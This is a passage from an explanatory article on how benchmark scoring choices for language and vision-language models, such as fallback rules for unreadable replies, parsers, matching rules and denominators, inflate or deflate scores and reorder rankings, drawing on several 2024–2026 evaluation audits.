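The company that runs a model can also affect its measured compliance. Dai and Fan had to exclude Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B because the provider returned an error whenever the system message asked for a bare integer. A scoring program that counts errors as failures would record these models as never complying. Dai and Fan also tested a reseller that offered access to Claude, GPT and Grok models under many names. All eight Claude names they tested gave nearly identical answers, and the operator later confirmed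 that requests to all of them went to a single Claude model running inside software for coding agents. Requests to the GPT and Grok names went to one small OpenAI model. A compliance rate measured through such a service could belong to a different model from the one named in the results table.

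## How far format failures change benchmark totals and rankings

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. Model A follows the required format in 95% of its replies and gets 70% of those right. Model B follows the format in 70% of its replies and gets 85% of those right. The table gives their scores, in percent, under three fallback rules for replies that break the format.

| Fallback rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
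|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the reply wrong | 66.5 | 59.5 | A by 7.0 |
| Guess an option at random | 67.75 | 67.0 | A by 0.75 |
| Drop the question | 70.0 | 85.0 | B by 15.0 |

The replies are the same in every row. If g is the average credit that a failed reply receives, the score is:

**Score = F × accuracy among compliant replies + (1 − F) × g**

Marking failures wrong sets g to 0, and guessing among four options sets it to 0.25. Dropping the question has the same effect as setting g to the model's own accuracy among compliant replies, which is 0.85 for B and 0.70 for A. B has six times as many failures as A, so it gains six times as much from any shared increase in g. The two models tie at g = 0.28, just above the value for a random guess. With three options per question and the same accuracies, guessing would put B ahead, 69.5 to 68.2.

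Random guessing also makes scores vary between runs. On a test of 1,000 questions, B would finish ahead of A in about one run in six, even though A scores higher on average.

None of the three rules establishes which model has higher content accuracy, which lies between 66.5% and 71.5% for A and between 59.5% and 89.5% for B. A is certainly ahead if fewer than 23% of B's failed replies contain the right answer, and B is certainly ahead if more than 40% do.

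### What eight image benchmarks do with unreadable replies

Real benchmarks use all of these rules and some more unusual ones. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Six of the benchmarks invent an answer, and none of their papers reports how much of a score comes from invented answers.

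| Benchmark | What the code does when it finds no answer |
|---|---|
| MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | Picks the option whose text looks most like the reply |
| MMMU, ScienceQA | Picks an option at random |
| POPE | Records "yes" |
| MathVista | Has a language model look for the answer, then picks the closest option |
| MathVision | Marks the reply wrong |

The closest-option rule compares the characters in a reply with those in each option and has no minimum similarity, so it always picks an option. In MMAD, which tests whether models can spot defects in industrial parts, if a model replies "The object is a nail" to a yes-or-no question, the code records "Yes" because that option shares more characters with the reply than "No" does.

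Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models that fit on one 16 GB graphics card. They saved the replies, scored them with each benchmark's released code, then rescored them with every unreadable reply marked wrong. The table shows how many points the fallback rule added to each score, with the percentage of replies that reached the fallback in brackets.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Pixtral | Llama 3.2 |
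|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 21.2 (29) | 22.0 (37) |
| MMMU | 4.0 (27) | 0.7 (4) | 4.7 (17) | 2.7 (16) | 8.7 (21) |
| OmniMedVQA | 0.5 (1) | 1.3 (1.5) | 1.0 (1) | 8.3 (39) | 1.8 (6) |
| PMC-VQA | 1.5 (4) | 0 (0) | 0.2 (1) | 9.7 (61) | 2.0 (12) |
| POPE | 1.7 (5) | 0 (0) | 0.3 (0.3) | 2.5 (5) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| ScienceQA | 6.2 (20) | 7.0 (23) | 2.7 (7) | 11.8 (34) | 30.3 (84) |
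| MathVista | 0.4 (3) | 1.1 (3) | 0.4 (1) | 1.7 (4) | 0.7 (4) |
| MathVision | 0 (61) | 0 (56) | 0 (61) | 0 (69) | 0 (54) |

On MMAD's 1,670 questions, the fallback raised Pixtral's score from 44.4% to 65.6% and Llama's from 52.2% to 74.1%. It made no difference to the other three models, which always gave a readable letter. A developer who tested the code only on those three would have had no reason to suspect the fallback.

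The change in score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the number of failures. Pixtral on MMAD and Gemma on MMMU failed about equally often, but Pixtral gained 21.2 points and Gemma gained 4.0. MMAD's questions have only two options, and the closest-option rule tends to pick the one that is usually right. It gave Pixtral credit for about 72% of its unreadable replies, whereas a coin toss would have given credit for half. If g were 0.72, model B in the opening example would beat model A by 11 points.

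Stricter prompting would probably not have solved the problem. MMAD's prompt already ends with "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly", and Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The length limit was not the main cause either, since the fallback still added 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Llama when Hasan and Lwowski raised the limit from 16 tokens to 64.

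MathVision's swing is zero by definition, because the table compares each fallback with marking failures wrong, which MathVision already does. Hasan and Lwowski use MathVision's zeros to argue that the damage comes from the fallback and not from wordy replies. They are right about undeserved credit, but MathVision's code could not extract an answer from at least half of each model's replies. Some of those replies may contain right answers, which would make the scores too low. Hasan and Lwowski acknowledge that a zero does not show that the code found the answers the models gave.

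### What the unreadable replies contained

A swing shows that two rules give different results, but not which rule is more accurate. To find out which, Hasan and Lwowski had people read 130 of the MMAD replies from Pixtral and Llama, 110 that the parser could not read and 20 that it could. The readers saw the question, the options and the whole reply, but not the right answer or any rule's result. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or contradicted itself.

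One reader was an author of the paper, and the other did not know its hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both read. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, matched the human label on 127 of the 130 replies.

Of the 110 unreadable replies, only 23% chose an option and 17% gave the right answer. The closest-option rule marked 72% of them correct. Marking failures wrong gave none of them credit, including replies such as "No." that plainly answered the question.

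On MMAD, about a third of the two models' replies were unreadable. If the sample is representative, marking them all wrong made the scores roughly 6 points too low, while picking the closest option made them more than 15 points too high, an error about three times as large. Hasan and Lwowski rightly conclude that neither rule recovers what the models said.

The closest-option rule can also mark right answers wrong. PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, runs its matching code on every reply, even when the parser has already read a letter from it. On 153 of 600 questions, this code replaced a right answer from Llama with a different option. The replacements lowered Llama's score by 21.0 points overall, while the fallback added 2.0, so its official score was 19.0 points lower than a plain reading of the letters would give. Of 48 Llama replies examined more closely, 17 gave the right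 answer, and the official code rejected 15 of those.

### Errors in finding the answer

ScienceQA's largest error comes from its parser. The code accepts only the exact wording "The answer is B.", but the models usually wrote "The answer is (B)." 507 of Llama's replies failed, and 460 of those used the parenthesised form. None had hit the length limit.

The code then discarded these answers and guessed. Llama's official score was 44.8%, of which 30.3 points came from guesses, so marking the failures wrong would have lowered it to about 14.5%. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted answers with or without parentheses and marked the remaining failures wrong, the same replies scored 74.3%, 29.5 points above the official score. The number of failures would probably change with another prompt, which is one reason Hasan and Lwowski exclude ScienceQA from their main estimate.

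Likelihood scoring avoids parsing, but it was less accurate than the closest-option rule in one test. On 600 medical questions from OmniMedVQA, Llama gave the letter A the highest probability 459 times, although A was right only 29% of the time. Its accuracy was 40.3% by likelihood and 56.5% with the closest-option rule, apparently because its preference for A outweighed the information it got from the images.

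A parser can choose the wrong letter even when it finds one in every reply. Hasan and Lwowski tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on MMAD, and the parser never needed its fallback. The model usually repeated the options while it reasoned, so its replies contained several letters. MMAD's developers released 13 evaluation scripts that share a parser, but 11 keep the last letter it finds and two keep the first. The same replies scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first.

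Taking the last letter is the better choice here, since it matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies that had finished reasoning. Hasan and Lwowski describe this model as fully compliant, but they check only whether the parser finds a letter. A reply with a page of reasoning before the letter breaks MMAD's instruction to answer directly, so the compliance rate F would be far lower if it measured whether replies followed that instruction.

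### The same replies under two matching rules

Text-only language models have the same problem. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. One of these, RedSage-Bench, comes with several rules for comparing a reply with the correct letter, including exact match and prefix match, which requires only that the reply begin with that letter. Its developers don't say which rule is official.

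| Model | Exact match (%) | Prefix match (%) | Rank, exact | Rank, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 6 | 6 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 7 | 4 (tied) |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 9 | 7 |

Primus-Merged, a small model trained for security work, often followed the right letter with prose, so it scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. RedSage-Qwen3, built by the benchmark's developers, scored 75 points lower under exact match than under prefix match. GPT-5.4 scored the same under both rules but fell from first place under prefix match because Sonnet gained 0.8 points.

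### The choice of denominator

The widest gap in the audit comes from a fallback rule that excludes format failures from the score. In one task from CTI-Bench, a model reads a description of a software flaw and must end its reply with a code for the type of weakness. The parser found a code in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both codes were correct. Gemma-4 therefore scores 100.0% under CTI-Bench's own rule, which divides correct answers by readable replies, but 0.2% when the divisor is all the questions.

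Other models had the same problem as Gemma. Primus-Nemotron, another security model, scored 100.0% on a task from a different benchmark when the score excluded its unreadable replies, and 9.4% when it included them.

Neither of Gemma's figures reflects its ability. Many of its replies were a repeated string of digits, and others were blank. Berriche and colleagues then reran every model with a standard set-up that gave each model prompts in its own chat format and used a language model to read the answers. Gemma scored 70.9% on the same task. The 0.2% accuracy correctly describes its replies in the first run but greatly understates its knowledge of software flaws.

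Other failures in the audit also left no answer for a lenient parser to extract. CyberMetric prompts models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma copied "ANSWER: X" verbatim in 404 of 500 replies, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing 490 times. With the X removed from the prompt and the standard set-up in place, Gemma's score rose from 4.0% to 95.2% and Foundation-Sec's from 1.0% to 85.2%.

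GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval without answering any questions. The benchmark allows five tokens per reply, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 and returned an error message to all 2,189 requests. The scoring code searched these messages for the letters A to D, and what it found sometimes matched the correct answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

### When the order of the models changes

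These errors greatly change individual scores. They change the ranking of two models only if the difference in how much they affect each model's score is larger than the gap between the scores.

Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in model rankings when they kept each benchmark's parser and varied only the fallback rule. The strongest model generally stayed first. A different model led on MMMU when they marked parsing failures wrong, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The fallback raised the scores of Pixtral and Llama the most, but even with 22 extra points on MMAD, Llama remained below Qwen3-VL-8B's 83.7%.

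This result covers only five models, however, and models A and B are an example of how the fallback can decide the order when two scores are close. Hasan and Lwowski point out that three points often separate first place from fifth on a crowded leaderboard. Changing the parser had a clearer effect than changing the fallback. Llama moved from last place to fourth when the ScienceQA parser accepted the parentheses.

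Other comparisons suggest that reading the answers differently can change how models rank. On RedSage-Bench, changing the matching rule alone changed the leader. In the 36-model study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, using a strict text pattern to read answers moved Qwen-3 32B down almost 18 places on multiple-choice questions. In 2023, a change in scoring code put LLaMA-65B behind Falcon-40B on MMLU.

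The ranking changes in the cybersecurity audit have more than one cause. Under the standard set-up, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, and on SecEval the old and new rankings correlated at only 0.03. But this set-up changed the scoring and also the prompts and generation settings, which altered many replies.

Berriche and colleagues used a fixed text pattern to separate the two effects. They first scored the old and new replies with the pattern, so any change in the ranking came from the replies. They then scored the new replies once with the pattern and once with a language model, so any change came from the scoring. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings in each comparison. A lower correlation means more reordering.

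| Benchmark | New replies, same scoring | Same replies, new scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, computer security | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |

New replies changed the order of the models more than the scoring method did on five of the eight benchmarks, and the scoring method mattered more on the other three. On AthenaBench, the scoring method hardly mattered. The low figures for MMLU are partly due to close scores. This test has only 100 questions and all ten models scored between 74% and 90% in the new set-up, so a few replies that the two methods score differently can move a model several places.

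### The linguistics contest before and after parsing

*The IOL-AI Challenge* gives scores for frontier models before and after its organisers cleaned up the answers, for example by removing item labels and splitting answers that a model had put on a single line. Each score is the geometric mean of the share of exact matches and the character overlap with the reference answer, so it is not an accuracy.

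| Model | Raw score | After parsing | Tasks in the right line format, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.9 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 71.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 14.3 |

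The first four models had the same format rate, which corresponds to 13 of 14 tasks, but they gained 14.1, 0, 6.8 and 0 points. A format rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many points a model has lost, because the loss depends on which answers the formatting spoiled and whether they were right.

Parsing also put Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The organisers sent the two frontier models with the highest parsed scores, Claude and Gemini, to the olympiad's human jury. On the raw scores, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone in Gemini's place. Claude received 79.5 points, enough for a gold medal, and Gemini received 60.5, enough for silver.

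The organisers had developed their cleaning script on an older set of linguistics problems, so they are less likely to have fitted it to particular models' answers in the contest. With so few tasks, though, the four-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that either is better at linguistics.

### When the conclusion survives

A study can reach the right conclusion even if it misreports every score. One example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models had memorised the public GSM8K problems. It used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic problems written to resemble GSM8K. A model that had memorised the public problems should score lower on the new ones.

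Zhang and colleagues' scoring program took the last number in each response and compared it with the right answer character by character. It rejected "24.0" where the answer was 24, and remarks after the answer often made it extract the wrong text. To check how much these errors mattered, the researchers had people extract the answers for 11 models. In the table, the gap is the GSM1k score minus the GSM8K score, in percentage points, so a negative gap suggests memorisation.

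| Model | GSM1k, automatic | GSM1k, human | Gap, automatic | Gap, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.825 | 0.952 | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.928 | 0.949 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.744 | 0.933 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.832 | 0.901 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.853 | 0.875 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 0.366 | 0.375 | −4.9 | −4.7 |

Claude 3 Opus rose from 0.825 to 0.952, which moved it from eighth to first among the 11 models. Claude 3 Sonnet went from tenth to fourth. Yet no model's gap changed by more than 2.6 points, and Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful change in their conclusion about overfitting.

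The gap changed little because the program made similar mistakes on both sets of problems. These mistakes lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 12.7 points on GSM1k and 15.3 on GSM8K, so most of the error cancelled out in the subtraction. An evaluator can expect this only when comparing one model's scores on similar questions with the same prompt. The errors do not cancel out in the same way between Claude and GPT-4o, because the program misread their replies at very different rates.

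The human check supports the study's findings better for models that showed little sign of memorisation than for models that did worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues picked the 11 models mainly for their high scores, and these are largely the models that showed little sign of memorisation. The study's more striking claim is that others, such as the Phi models and most Mistral models, did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points across all the models tested. The check included no Phi model, and its only Mistral model was Mistral Large, in which Zhang and colleagues had already found little sign of memorisation. CodeLlama is the only model in the check with a clear gap, and that gap hardly changed.

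Scoring the same benchmark differently can lead to different conclusions. When a modification changes how a model writes, scoring errors no longer cancel out. Da and colleagues found that skipping layers appeared to help their model under one GSM8K filter and harm it under the other. The cybersecurity audit found a larger effect on the MMLU computer security questions, where three models trained for security work took the first three places in the original set-up. Primus-Nemotron led with 87%, while GPT-5.4 scored 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%. In the standard set-up, Sonnet scored 90%, GPT-5.4 scored 87%, and the best security model came sixth. Some of the change comes from new prompts, and the margin of error on such a small test is up to 7.5 points either way, but the first ranking is still poor evidence that specialised training beats a frontier model.

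### What better reporting would cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the share of replies that reached the fallback. The scoring code already has to detect these replies, so this takes only a counter and one extra column. Readers would have seen that Gemma's 100.0% came with a failure rate of 99.8%. They would still have missed the 9.5-point difference for the reasoning model on MMAD, because that model's failure rate was zero. Hasan and Lwowski therefore also ask evaluators to state which part of the reply the parser searches and which letter it keeps if it finds several.

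Benchmarks that substitute a random guess when they can't extract an answer could instead award the guess's expected score, for example a quarter of a point on a four-option question. This takes no extra work and removes the random variation that guessing adds to scores, but it still gives credit for answers the model never gave.

Hasan and Lwowski's second recommendation is to publish scores under two rules, one that marks unreadable replies wrong and one that picks the closest option. This takes very little computing time if the evaluator has saved the replies. A difference between the two scores shows that the rule matters, but the scores don't give a reliable range for content accuracy. On PMC-VQA, Llama scored lower under the closest-option rule. A lenient parser would often be better than picking the closest option, since it searches for the answer the model gave.

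An extraction step before the fallback takes more compute, because a second model has to process the replies, but it can be very effective. The closest-option rule added 10 points to the score when Hasan and Lwowski skipped MathVista's extraction step, and 0.9 points when they kept it.

Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read and grade every reply, which took 486,620 calls. People checked a random sample of 80 verdicts and agreed with all of them. On 120 cases chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.4 was right 113 times. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the other nine models' replies on nearly all the tasks. No model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. These checks are good evidence for the method, but few evaluators will want to pay for half a million extra calls when a text pattern can extract the answer from most multiple-choice replies.

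The most direct check is for people to read the failures. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes about one person-day per benchmark. A language model whose labels match the human ones can then label the remaining failures. The estimate seems realistic for yes-or-no questions about machine parts, but security reports or medical answers would probably take longer and need readers who know the subject.

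Berriche and colleagues also want developers to publish a record for every task, with the exact prompt, length limit, parser, fallback rule and denominator. This takes writing time but no computing. It would fill a gap, since they looked for 72 settings and could not determine 44 of them from the benchmarks' documentation alone. They also recommend saving the raw replies so that others can apply a new parser or denominator without rerunning the model. Changing the prompt or length limit still requires a new run, which is impossible if the model is closed and its developer has withdrawn it.
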